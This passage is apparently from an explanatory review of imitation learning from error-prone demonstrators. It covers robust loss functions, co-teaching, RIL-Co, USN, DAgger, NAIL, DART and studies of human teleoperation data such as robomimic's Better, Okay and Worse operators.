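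Even a correct table may not stop a network from memorising wrong labels. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that if a network can memorise its training data, and right actions are usually recorded correctly, minimising the corrected loss amounts to minimising the ordinary one. For an image where the driver coasted, predicting coasting with certainty gives the recording a probability of 0.8, while predicting braking with certainty gives it only 0.2. The corrected loss is therefore still lowest when the network fits each recording individually.

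### Losses that limit the penalty for disagreement

Another approach, which doesn't require knowing the flip rates, is to replace the log loss with the absolute error. The log loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong recording can produce a very large loss when the network is confident in a different action. The absolute error adds up the gaps between the network's probability for each action and the recording, which counts as 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others. The total is 2(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the recorded action, so it can't exceed 2.

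| Probability of the recorded action | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |

For the ten braking and coasting recordings, the total absolute error is 16(1 − p) + 4p, or 16 − 12p, where p is now the probability of braking. This is lowest at p = 1, so minimizing the absolute error trains the policy to always choose the majority action, and it brakes every time even at temperature 1. At a stop sign that most drivers rolled through, a policy trained this way would roll through every time, whereas one trained with the log loss and sampled at temperature 1 would at least stop as often as the drivers did.

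Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general result for losses of this kind. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. When a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other labels, the average loss on the noisy data is

$$R_\eta = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big) R + \frac{C\eta}{k-1},$$

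where R is the average loss on error-free data. If η is below (k − 1)/k, the number multiplying R is positive, so whichever network minimises one also minimises the other. The limit is 50% for two actions and 80% for five, exactly as for the vote.

Ghosh and colleagues extended the result to noise rates that vary between states, as long as the rate in every state stays below the limit. They also extended it to errors that favour particular wrong labels, as long as the right label is more likely than each wrong one. Both extensions require that some network could reach zero loss on error-free data, and both concern the average loss over unlimited data. In a finite data set, a network that memorises every recording brings the absolute error to zero too.

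The practical drawback of the absolute error is slow learning. If the network gives the recorded action probability p, training changes that action's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p under the log loss and to 2p(1 − p) under the absolute error. At p = 0.01, these are 0.99 and about 0.02. Under the absolute error, recorded actions that the network considers very unlikely therefore have little effect on training. This protects the network from wrong recordings, but it also slows learning from correct ones that it hasn't yet fitted.

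Most later work looks for a compromise. The 2018 paper's generalised cross entropy is

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

which approaches the log loss as q approaches 0 and becomes half the absolute error at q = 1. With q = 0.7, a recording to which the network gives a probability of 0.01 costs 1.37. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes losses that instead mix a robust term with an ordinary one. The search continues: *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general recipe for making a loss symmetric, and reports promising results on both artificial and natural noise.

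### Training on the examples that fit

Networks learn regular patterns first, so a recording that still has a high loss after some training is more likely to be wrong. An engineer can therefore have the training program compute the loss for every recording in each small batch, drop the fraction r with the highest losses, and train the network on the rest. The engineer usually sets r close to the expected noise rate.

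A network that selects its own data can get stuck. Once it has fitted a wrong recording, that recording has a low loss and the network keeps selecting it. *Co-teaching* (2018) addresses this by training two networks that select data for each other. If S₁ and S₂ are the low-loss recordings that the first and second networks pick from the same batch, the updates are

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 - \lambda \nabla \sum_{i \in S_2} \ell_i(\theta_1), \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 - \lambda \nabla \sum_{i \in S_1} \ell_i(\theta_2),$$

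where θ₁ and θ₂ are the networks' weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on recording i and λ is the step size. The two networks start from different random weights, so they are less likely to memorise the same errors. The method worked on extremely noisy labels in simulated experiments, but its developers left a theoretical guarantee to future work.

Selection treats a high loss as a sign of error, but rare correct actions also have a high loss. If one driver in the data crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through, the method will probably drop that recording.

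### RIL-Co

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* combines a symmetric loss with a pair of networks for imitation learning. Its method, RIL-Co, has the learner act in a simulator rather than using behaviour cloning. Meanwhile, a classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from those in the demonstrations, and the learner earns a reward for pairs that the classifier mistakes for demonstrations. An earlier method, GAIL, works the same way, but it learns to copy the whole mixture when given both good and bad demonstrations.

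RIL-Co changes what the classifier compares. On one side are all the demonstrations. On the other, half the weight goes to the learner's own behaviour and half to demonstrations that look bad. Let α be the share of expert data, and let κ measure how far the learner already behaves like the expert, from 0 to 1. With a symmetric loss, the classifier's average loss is

$$\Big(\alpha - \frac{\kappa}{2}\Big) R_{\text{expert vs. non-expert}} + \text{a term that the classifier cannot affect.}$$

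If α is greater than one half, the multiplier stays positive throughout training, so the classifier learns to separate expert from non-expert behaviour even though nobody has labelled which is which. In theory, the method therefore tolerates any share of bad data below 50%.

RIL-Co finds demonstrations that look bad by splitting the data in two and training one classifier on each half. Each classifier picks the pairs in its own half that it scores as least expert-like and passes them to the other classifier as examples of bad behaviour.

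The experiments used four simulated walking and running tasks. The researchers mixed 10,000 state-action pairs from a well-trained agent with up to 7,500 from five weaker versions of it, so up to 43% of the data was bad. With 20% or more bad data, RIL-Co beat every other method tested, including behaviour cloning and GAIL. With less bad data, it roughly matched the best of them, and on purely expert data GAIL tended to do better. Using the symmetric loss and the pair of classifiers together worked better than using either alone.

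The theorem assumes that the classifier has real examples of non-expert behaviour, but in practice the method has to estimate which examples those are. At a stop sign where 80% of the recordings show drivers rolling through, nothing in the data identifies rolling through as the bad behaviour, and the classifiers may well label the full stops as non-expert instead.

### USN

*USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) covers recordings of good behaviour that somebody has labelled badly. For example, a company might hire amateurs to label the driver's actions in existing videos. A wrong label doesn't affect the next state, unlike a wrong action by the noisy expert described earlier.

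With state-independent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the correct action. With state-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the state, so similar states tend to get the same wrong label.

USN estimates how overconfident the network is in each batch and uses this to decide how many high-loss examples to treat as suspect. For each suspect example, it picks a random action other than the recorded one and trains the network to make that action less likely, alongside the usual training on all the data. The idea is that a random other action is more likely to be wrong than the recorded action is to be right. With four actions and evenly spread errors in 40% of the labels, these probabilities are 87% and 60%.

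USN's rule for choosing suspect examples is less convincing. As published, the rule treats 90% of the batch as suspect when the overconfidence measure is 0.1, but only 60% when it is 0.4. USN therefore selects fewer examples when its evidence of noise is stronger, so its benefit may have little to do with finding the wrong labels.

In LunarLander, a simulated game of landing a spacecraft, Yu and colleagues tested USN both with behaviour cloning and with BCQ, a more complex method that uses a cloned policy to rule out unlikely actions. These are the average scores with a noise rate of 40%, where higher is better:

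| Method | State-independent noise | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, log loss | −72.4 | −159.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, generalised cross entropy | −498.6 | −631.3 |
| Behaviour cloning with USN | 217.6 | 195.9 |
| BCQ, log loss | 197.7 | −116.9 |
| BCQ, generalised cross entropy | 197.9 | 10.3 |
| BCQ with USN | 198.9 | 70.8 |

State-dependent noise lowered the score in every row, drastically so with BCQ. USN helped most where the log loss failed. The robust loss made behaviour cloning much worse but improved BCQ under state-dependent noise, so a loss that is proven robust can still produce a bad policy.

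Memorisation probably doesn't explain why ordinary behaviour cloning scored poorly here, because the network had at most a few thousand weights to fit 50,000 recorded steps. More plausible causes are that actions were sampled at temperature 1, or that small mistakes accumulated during the landing.

Results were more mixed on three Atari video games. Adding USN to GAIL raised the average score in every test, but by amounts ranging from large to negligible. RIL-Co did badly on two of the games. In Hero, with 30% state-independent noise, it scored 428, while GAIL scored 12,963. A rival method's developers ran this test, though, and each learner had only one recorded game to learn from.

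In the driving simulator CARLA, a network had to recover the right navigation command from noisy labels. At a noise rate of 10%, USN raised the network's accuracy from 31.7% to 37.8%. Guessing uniformly at random among the four commands would give 25%. The researchers didn't report whether the car drove better.

### Why regular errors are hard to detect

Noise that varies with the state doesn't always make training fail. In the USN experiments, the right action was still the most common label in every kind of state. Yu and colleagues drew each recording's error rate from a bell curve around the average, regardless of the state, so the state affected only which wrong action was chosen. At an average noise rate of 40%, the right action therefore kept about 60% of the labels in any large group of similar states.

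Their evidence that a high loss reveals wrong actions is also limited because they trained a behaviour-cloning network on error-free demonstrations before measuring its loss on noisy ones. The loss rose with the noise rate because the network had already learned the right actions. A network that has only noisy data can't learn the right actions first, and it learns a regular error as readily as a correct action.

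The running example shows the effect. Suppose a network has trained just long enough to match the frequencies in each kind of state, without memorising individual recordings. Its losses are roughly as follows:

| Recordings | Number | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions away from stop signs | 890 | 0.07 |
| Failures to stop at stop signs | 40 | 0.22 |
| Full stops at stop signs | 10 | 1.61 |
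| Slips away from stop signs | 60 | 2.76 |

An engineer who knows that exactly 100 recordings are wrong might drop the 100 with the highest losses. This removes all 60 slips, but also all ten correct full stops and 30 of the 40 failures to stop. A second network wouldn't prevent this, since it would learn the same frequencies from the same data. The overall noise rate falls from 10% to about 1%, but the rate at the stop signs rises from 80% to 100%.

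## What wrong actions do to a task of many steps

The training methods described so far treat each recorded decision as a separate example. In a task of many steps, though, each action also affects what the learner sees next. If a learner steers a car too far to the left, it has to make its next decision from there, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next photograph a network has to label.

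A wrong action can put a car that learned by imitation in a position that recordings of competent driving rarely include, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car, trained by imitation, that steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover. Researchers call the mismatch between the recorded states and the states the learner reaches "distribution shift".

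### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a policy gets 0.1% of decisions wrong in the states that the drivers visited, and every decision after its first error is also wrong. On average, it gets about 5 decisions wrong on a trip of 100 decisions and about 368 wrong on a trip of 1,000, so a trip ten times as long has about 75 times as many wrong decisions. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

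The general bound follows the same reasoning. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, and an error at step h can spoil at most the H − h + 1 steps that remain, the expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-h+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound of this kind in 2010. Foster and colleagues note that it can't be improved in general, because Ross and Bagnell also found tasks with only three states in which the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

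### What DAgger gains by asking

DAgger, which asks the demonstrator about the states the learner reaches, was a response to this problem. In its early rounds the learner would drive badly, so the demonstrator shares control. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that drives in round t as

$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t,$$

where π\* is the demonstrator, π̂ₜ is the learner's current policy and βₜ is the probability that the demonstrator acts. Over many rounds, the average of βₜ has to approach zero, so that the learner ends up mostly in states of its own making. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the learner doesn't have to retrain on all the old data each time. Any "no-regret" method will do, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

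How much this helps depends on how easily the demonstrator can recover from a wrong action. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, μ, the most that one wrong action can reduce the expected reward if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With n recordings, |Π| candidate policies and a reward of up to one point for each of H steps, the older guarantee for behaviour cloning limits the loss to about H² log|Π| / n. For DAgger, the limit is about μH log|Π| / n. If a driver can correct a drift within a second or two, μ is small and the limit for DAgger grows only in proportion to H. But if one wrong action can send the car off a bridge, μ can be as large as H and the advantage disappears.

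*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger and reports that the method beat earlier ones in two video games. A person supplied the corrections in a racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied them in Super Mario Bros. DAgger is harder to use outside a simulator. Laskey and colleagues say that people find the corrections tedious to give, a half-trained robot may get into dangerous states, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing.

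### Behaviour cloning from a clean demonstrator

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning with the log loss can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps, so the long-held conclusion that long tasks require online imitation is often too pessimistic.

In the simplest case, every candidate policy picks a single action in each state, and one of the candidates is the driver's own policy. If another candidate departs from the driver's choices at least once in a fraction q of trips, each recorded trip has a probability q of showing a mismatch, so the candidate matches all n recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded trips, there is a 95% chance that every candidate matching all the recordings departs from the driver in at most 1.7% of trips. In the other trips, it makes the same choices as the driver throughout, so it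 never reaches an unfamiliar state. The 1.7% figure doesn't depend on how long the trips are.

The log loss extends this argument to policies that give probabilities. Adding up the logarithms over a recording gives the logarithm of a product, so minimising the total loss means choosing the policy under which the complete recorded trips are most probable. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times

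$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the only reward is one point for arriving, the horizon plays no part. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does for DAgger in forgiving tasks. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and demonstrator did not widen as the runs got longer.

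This result holds only if the candidates include the demonstrator's policy and the learner uses the same network at every step. Learning a separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of H. A demonstrator who acts partly at random can also bring back the square in the worst case. Under the same conditions, online imitation has no general advantage over behaviour cloning, yet in practice it often does better. Sriraman and colleagues mention others' suggestion that one reason is that the candidates often don't include the demonstrator's policy. For instance, a person showing a robot what to do may see things that the robot's cameras don't.

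They propose another reason, which is that the demonstrator makes mistakes, so even a good copy falls short of the clean expert.

### Why a noisy expert can hide the right action

Suppose a route has 100 junctions. The correct action at each of the first 99 is to go straight on, and any other choice leads onto a motorway with no exits. At the last junction it is to turn left, and the learner knows everything about the route except whether to turn left or right there.

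A driver with a noise rate of 10% goes straight on 90% of the time at each junction before the last, and would turn left 90% of the time at the last one. The right action is therefore the most common one at every junction. However, only about one recorded trip in 34,000 reaches the last junction, which leaves too few recordings there for a majority vote to help. At this noise rate, 22 recordings of a junction are enough to make a wrong majority very unlikely, but collecting 22 recordings of the last junction would take about 750,000 trips.

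Sriraman and colleagues use a task like this one to prove that the problem affects every offline method, not just behaviour cloning. They allow the learner to know the noise rate η and the error distribution ν. It can then train with a corrected log loss, which mixes each candidate policy with the known noise before comparing it with the recordings, much as the forward correction does for wrong labels. For a clean expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the number of recordings that suffices is, up to a constant,

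$$n \approx (1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is now the permitted difference between the learner's runs and the clean expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any offline method needs a number that grows at least as fast as (1 − η)^−(H+1), so the exponential growth is unavoidable.

The growth comes from the chance of an error-free run, (1 − η)^H. When one error ruins the rest of a run, only error-free runs show what the clean expert does at the end.

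| Noise rate | Decisions per run | Error-free runs | Factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 500 | 1 in 150 | 155 |
| 20% | 31 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 46,000 |

The factor stays small as long as the demonstrator makes no more than about one error per run. Beyond that, it soon grows too large to be practical. For example, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting them all right is about one in 10²⁶.

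### Asking the noisy expert about the learner's own states

Suppose instead that the learner drives the route with 100 junctions while the same error-prone driver sits in the passenger seat and says what to do at each one. The driver is still wrong 10% of the time, but a wrong answer no longer moves the car. The learner already knows to go straight on at the first 99 junctions, so it reaches the last one on every trip. It therefore gets 22 answers for the last junction in 22 trips, rather than needing 750,000 recordings of the driver.

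Errors in the answers are ordinary label noise, like the mistakes of an amateur who labels existing videos, and majority votes handle them well. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the learner's answers closely match the noisy expert's in the states the learner itself visits, its runs also closely match the clean expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, converting the first match into the second introduces a factor of about 1/(1 − η)², whatever the horizon H. Offline, the corresponding factor is (1 − η)^−(H+2).

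Their algorithm, NAIL, starts by giving every candidate policy the same weight. In each round it does the following:

1. It forms the weighted average of the candidates and acts on that policy for a whole run.
2. It asks the noisy expert for an action in each of the H states visited, without carrying out the answers.
3. It multiplies the weight of each candidate π by

$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_\eta(a'_h \mid s_h)\Big)^{1/H},$$

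where a′ₕ is the expert's answer at step h, and π_η is the candidate mixed with the known noise. Candidates that made the answers more probable therefore gain weight relative to the others. After n rounds, NAIL picks one of the rounds at random and returns the averaged policy from it.

About H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds suffice for NAIL, so doubling the horizon multiplies that number by four instead of squaring it. This bound isn't necessarily better than the offline one for short tasks. With a noise rate of 10%, an ε of 0.1 and constants left out, NAIL's bound is almost three times the offline one at 100 decisions, but about 3,500 times smaller at 200.

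### When nobody knows the noise rate

In practice nobody can tell the learner how often the demonstrator errs or which errors to expect. Sriraman and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, NAILGUN, for a clean expert who always takes the same action in a given state. It needs only a ceiling on the noise rate and a number ρ, the largest probability that the error distribution gives to any single action. NAILGUN works if

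$$\eta\,(1+\rho) < 1$$

when η is at its ceiling.

The condition η(1 + ρ) < 1 means that the right action must be the most common one. The expert gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong answer with probability at most ηρ, and the first is larger than the second exactly when η(1 + ρ) is below one. The error rate η must therefore stay below the same limits as for a majority vote, which are 50% if every error is the same wrong action (ρ = 1) and 80% if the errors are spread evenly over four (ρ = 1/4). At a stop sign where 80% of drivers roll through, η(1 + ρ) is 1.6, and asking the same drivers what to do would again produce a majority for rolling through.

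In each state, NAILGUN takes the action whose supporting candidate policies have the most total weight. It then multiplies the weight of every candidate that agrees with the expert's answer by a fixed number r, which is 4 for a noise ceiling of 20% and a ρ of 1/4. In a state where a candidate differs from the clean expert, the answer is right with a probability of at least 80%, and the candidate's weight relative to the clean expert's then falls to a quarter of its previous value. With a probability of at most 5%, the answer supports the candidate and its relative weight quadruples. Otherwise the relative weight doesn't change. On average, it falls by at least 45%.

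If the greedy policy makes a mistake anywhere in a run, the candidates that caused the mistake lose a fixed share of their weight on average, so the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the horizon.

### Adding numbers with an unreliable teacher

Neither algorithm is practical for neural networks as written, because each would have to keep a weight for every possible network. In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues kept the central idea of letting the learner act greedily and querying the noisy teacher at the states it reaches, but trained the network in the ordinary way. In one version, NAIL-F, the learner trains to predict the teacher's answer. In the other, NAIL-R, the learner proposes an answer and the training depends on the probability the teacher assigns to it. The researchers compared both with behaviour cloning and two versions of on-policy distillation, an established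 method for language models that differs from NAIL mainly in sampling the learner's runs at temperature 1.

The first task was to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 and writing down the running total at each step. The teacher was a small network that did this perfectly. To make it noisy, the researchers replaced each digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after the first wrong digit they made all the rest random. Because a random digit is right one time in seven, about one run in 340 contained no errors, rather than the one in 1,000 expected if every replacement were wrong.

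Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after three million runs. The original teacher had needed only about 160,000 clean examples to reach perfect accuracy. Without the noise, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as the theory for clean demonstrators predicts.

This test is harsh, and it suits NAIL. The teacher also answered at random whenever the learner's running total contained an earlier error, so a learner that sampled its actions lost the teacher's help as soon as it made a mistake. This is why one version of on-policy distillation stayed near chance even with a clean teacher. A human passenger, by contrast, could usually still give the driver sensible advice after a wrong turn.

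### Schoolwork from a teacher that gets everything wrong

The second task used the GSM-8K school mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The teacher was the same language model, with about a billion parameters, which solves about 60% of these problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. The learner was a smaller model from the same family that solved 9.09% before training. The noise came from raising the teacher's temperature. At temperature 4, the teacher often produced strings of random characters.

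With the teacher at temperature 1, all the online methods did much better than behaviour cloning, and the two that trained on the teacher's sampled answers reached roughly 40%. The learner may have been too small to copy the teacher exactly, which is one of the conditions for behaviour cloning to do well. With the teacher at temperature 4, behaviour cloning made the learner worse than it had been before training, and on-policy distillation also failed. NAIL-R raised the learner above its original 9.09%. Sriraman and colleagues count NAIL-F as a success in their appendix but not in the main text.

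A model can learn from a teacher that never solves a problem because raising the temperature doesn't change which next word is most likely to come from the teacher. The best continuation can therefore still be more common than any other, even when it is rare. NAIL-R reads the teacher's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from single answers. No human demonstrator could provide those probabilities, so NAIL-F's success at addition is better evidence for learning from people.

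### Demonstrators who repair their slips

The exponential result describes the worst case, in which an error is permanent, but most real errors can be corrected. For example, a driver who misses a turning can go round the block, and one who drifts towards the verge can steer back.

As a crude model, suppose a driver makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, and each mistake puts the car off course for ten decisions before the driver recovers. The car is then on course about 91% of the time, at the end of a ten-minute drive as well as at the beginning. Almost every recorded drive contains mistakes, but nearly all of them also contain useful examples of every stage of the trip. In the running example, drivers make mistakes in about 6% of decisions away from the stop signs, so a ten-minute drive without a mistake is practically impossible, yet the drivers still arrive.

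The case for online imitation is therefore strongest in tasks where an early mistake spoils everything after it, such as a long calculation, and weaker where people routinely recover from mistakes. The theory also leaves out the effort of answering: a passenger asked at every decision on a ten-minute drive would have to answer 6,000 times.

Sriraman and colleagues varied the length of the addition task and the noise rate, and found that a little noise sometimes made behaviour cloning learn faster or better. They suggest that the noise exposed the learner to states off the usual path. That explanation is doubtful for this task, because the teacher outputs random digits after its first error and so never demonstrates a recovery. It is more plausible for driving, where the demonstrator does recover from mistakes.

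### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

DART, a method by Laskey and colleagues, deliberately produces examples of recovery. It adds random disturbances to a person's commands while they steer the robot, so the person has to correct for them. The recording stores the action the person chose, not the disturbed one, so the learner gets the recovery without the wrong action that a natural slip would also have recorded.

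The disturbances should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make, but nobody knows those errors before training. DART therefore works in rounds. It collects some demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how far the policy's actions differ from the person's in the recorded states. For actions with several components, such as the joints of an arm, this gives a covariance matrix

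$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top},$$

where T is the number of steps and xₜ is the state at step t. The next round draws its disturbances from a bell curve with this covariance, after scaling it to the total error that the engineer expects of the finished robot. If the policy's steering typically differs from the driver's by 2°, for example, the disturbances will also be about 2° before scaling.

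In simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the demonstrator, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the most complex task, which used a humanoid body, DART needed as little as a third of the computing time. Its disturbances reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during training, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the demonstrator. When four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and grasp the one behind them, DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning.

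Laskey and colleagues also prove that disturbances bring the recorded runs closer to the robot's own whenever the robot makes some errors. This result is weaker than it appears because, without disturbances, their measure of distance is infinite as soon as the robot departs from a perfectly consistent demonstrator, so disturbances of any size count as an improvement. They acknowledge that disturbances don't help if the robot can copy the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data. Their proof also assumes that disturbances don't affect the demonstrator's choices, which may not be true of people.

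### Variety in states, consistency in actions

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) argue in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that recording as many unusual situations as possible can backfire, even if recoveries are useful. They distinguish two properties of a data set. Action divergence is how far the learned policy's action probabilities are from the demonstrator's in the same state. Transition diversity is how much the next state varies after the same action in the same state, for instance because the floor is slippery.

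They prove that the difference between the states the learner visits and those the demonstrator visits is at most

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H-t)\,D_t,$$

where Dₜ is the average action divergence at step t, measured in the states the learner reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the first step therefore counts 100 times as much as the same mismatch at the last. Training, however, reduces the mismatch only in states that appear in the recordings. Wider coverage helps because it brings more of the learner's states into the data, but only if the demonstrators' actions there are regular enough to learn.

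Suppose several drivers have drifted towards the verge. If they all ease the car back, the learner will learn to do the same from a few recordings. If some brake hard, some swerve and some wait, more recordings add more states without making clear what to do in them. Belkhale and colleagues recommend getting variety from different starting positions and from randomness in the system itself, while the demonstrator stays consistent. In a small data set, however, too much randomness spreads the recordings so thinly that the learner often ends up far from any of them.

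Their experiments support the argument, but only some of them test it directly. They added noise to robotics data sets, which shows cause and effect, and measured existing data sets from people and machines, which shows only correlation. In both, more varied states did not always go with more success. In several of the human data sets, less consistent actions often went with worse policies, but inconsistent demonstrators may also have been worse in other ways. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that more varied paths through a task improve the learned policy up to a point and then harm it.

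## What human operators' demonstrations contain and what they are worth

In most of the experiments described so far, software produced the errors by replacing actions or labels at random. People who steer robots produce different imperfections, such as pauses, detours, missed grasps and personal styles. This section describes what their recordings contain and how useful a weak operator's recordings are compared with a strong one's.

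### How people steer robots

According to *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), most operators now use a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse (a desktop knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted) because both are cheap. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) lists other options, including puppet-like devices and whole-body rigs. Some teams collect demonstrations without a robot. *FABG* (2025) describes a system called UMI, in which people hold a gripper with a camera on it.

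Steering a robot through a task is harder than doing the task by hand because the operator has to control many movements at once, often through a camera view that gives little sense of depth. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues explain in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) that novices therefore often complete the task but record it poorly, with jerky motion, stalls and repeated corrections. Their software scores each recording on four such faults, including opening and closing the gripper too often, and then tells the operator what to change. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved fastest, but a single person is very weak evidence.

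A consistent operator can also produce a recording that looks inconsistent. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that operators may rely on cues that the policy never receives. For example, an operator might always close the gripper when its shadow touches a cup. If the policy's camera can't see the shadow, the timing seems arbitrary.

### Detours in an ice-cream task

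Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, examined how untrained people steer a robot. They set up a robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by. Each person used an Xbox controller to make the arm pick up one of four jars and pour its topping onto an ice cream. Participants had up to three minutes to practise and then one attempt, which took about 84 seconds on average.

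Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in a simulator and marked every stretch of inefficient behaviour, and a third checked their work. They sorted these "sidetracks" into four types:

- **Exploration** is movement in several directions that has nothing to do with completing the task, often near the start.
- **A mistake** is a run of one kind of movement that doesn't help or does harm.
- **Alignment** is back-and-forth movement that leaves the robot closer to its target.
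- **A pause** is at least one second without any input.

People made 14.5 sidetracks on average, about one every six seconds, and spent about 48% of the recorded time on them. Yet 33 of the 40 people completed the task. Of these sidetracks, only the mistakes clearly count as wrong actions as defined earlier. Pauses and alignment mostly make a successful demonstration slower, so the 48% is not a noise rate.

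### Why random actions are a poor imitation of people

Researchers often test their methods on simulated human error. They add random noise to the actions of a program that performs the task well, or let a random policy take over some of the time. These errors are equally likely at every point in the task and go in all directions, so they tend to cancel out when a learner averages many recordings.

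The behaviour of the people in the atrium had two patterns that noise added to a program's actions does not have. They got sidetracked more often where one sub-task ended and the next began, such as between grasping the jar and lifting it. They also tended to use one control at a time. In 75% of the time steps in which the robot moved, it moved in only one way, such as forwards or upwards, while a trained program can easily combine several movements.

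The evidence for when sidetracks happen is weaker than the evidence for how much sidetracking there is. About 55% of the sidetracks fell in a window around the changes of sub-task that, by Fang and colleagues' description, covers 40% of the time steps, so the clustering is moderate. They also report that 59% of mistakes, 52% of explorations and 38% of pauses happened within four seconds of a change. The task has seven phases, so six changes. If the window extends four seconds on either side of each change, it covers up to 48 of the 84 seconds, or 57%, and these figures show no clustering. If it is four seconds wide in total, it covers only 29%, and the figures for mistakes and explorations are about twice what chance would give.

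Most alignment (73%) started and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup, partly because the experts counted a movement as alignment only if it brought the robot closer to its target.

These patterns matter for a majority vote because pauses are all the same action. They don't cancel out, as exploration in different directions may. Suppose most people stop to think when the gripper is just above the jar, so that 60 of the 100 steps recorded there contain no movement. A policy that sees only the current state and takes the most common action will also stop there. It will never start moving again as the people did, because nothing in the scene changes while it is stopped.

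The study covers one task, which each person attempted only once. Some of the exploration probably comes from learning the controller and might disappear after an hour of practice. One recording per person is also too few to distinguish habits from slips. Fang and colleagues described the imperfections but didn't train a policy on the recordings, so they didn't measure how much harm the imperfections do.

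### Better, Okay and Worse operators

The standard data for measuring that harm come from robomimic, a collection of tasks, recordings and training code released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six operators, some of them thousands of miles away, steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream. Each recorded 50 demonstrations of most tasks. The researchers labelled the two experienced operators "Better", the two adequate ones "Okay" and the two inexperienced ones "Worse".

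Two of the tasks matter here. In Can, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, it has to fit a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. Mandlekar and colleagues trained one kind of policy that sees only the current state and another that also has a memory of recent steps. These were the success rates on Square:

| Recordings | Average length | Success without memory | Success with memory |
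|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Better | 9 seconds | 59% | 66% |
| 100 Okay | 13 seconds | 27% | 45% |
| 100 Worse | 18 seconds | 22% | 39% |
| 100 Better and 100 Worse | 14 seconds | 47% | 73% |

Giving the policy memory helped with every group. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that what an operator does next may depend on what they have just done, not only on the current state. A policy with memory could, for example, learn that a pause ends.

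Adding the Worse recordings to the Better ones made the policy without memory succeed less often, but the policy with memory succeed more often. Whether weak recordings are worth keeping therefore depends on the learner, which matters for methods that remove or down-weight recordings from weak operators.

Clumsy recordings also did much less damage than deliberately wrong ones. An experienced operator recorded the Can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once correctly and once throwing the can out of reach. The policy with memory succeeded in 70% of its runs after training on all 200 recordings, compared with 92% after training on 100 recordings by the Worse operators and nearly 100% after training on 100 good ones. Half of the 200 recordings showed the wrong action once the arm had grasped the can, so a majority vote would have tied.

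### The data multiple

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how many extra recordings would make up for weaker operators, using demonstrations from robomimic's Better and Worse operators. Their "data multiple", k, is how many demonstrations a set needs, per demonstration in an all-Better set, to reach the same success rate.

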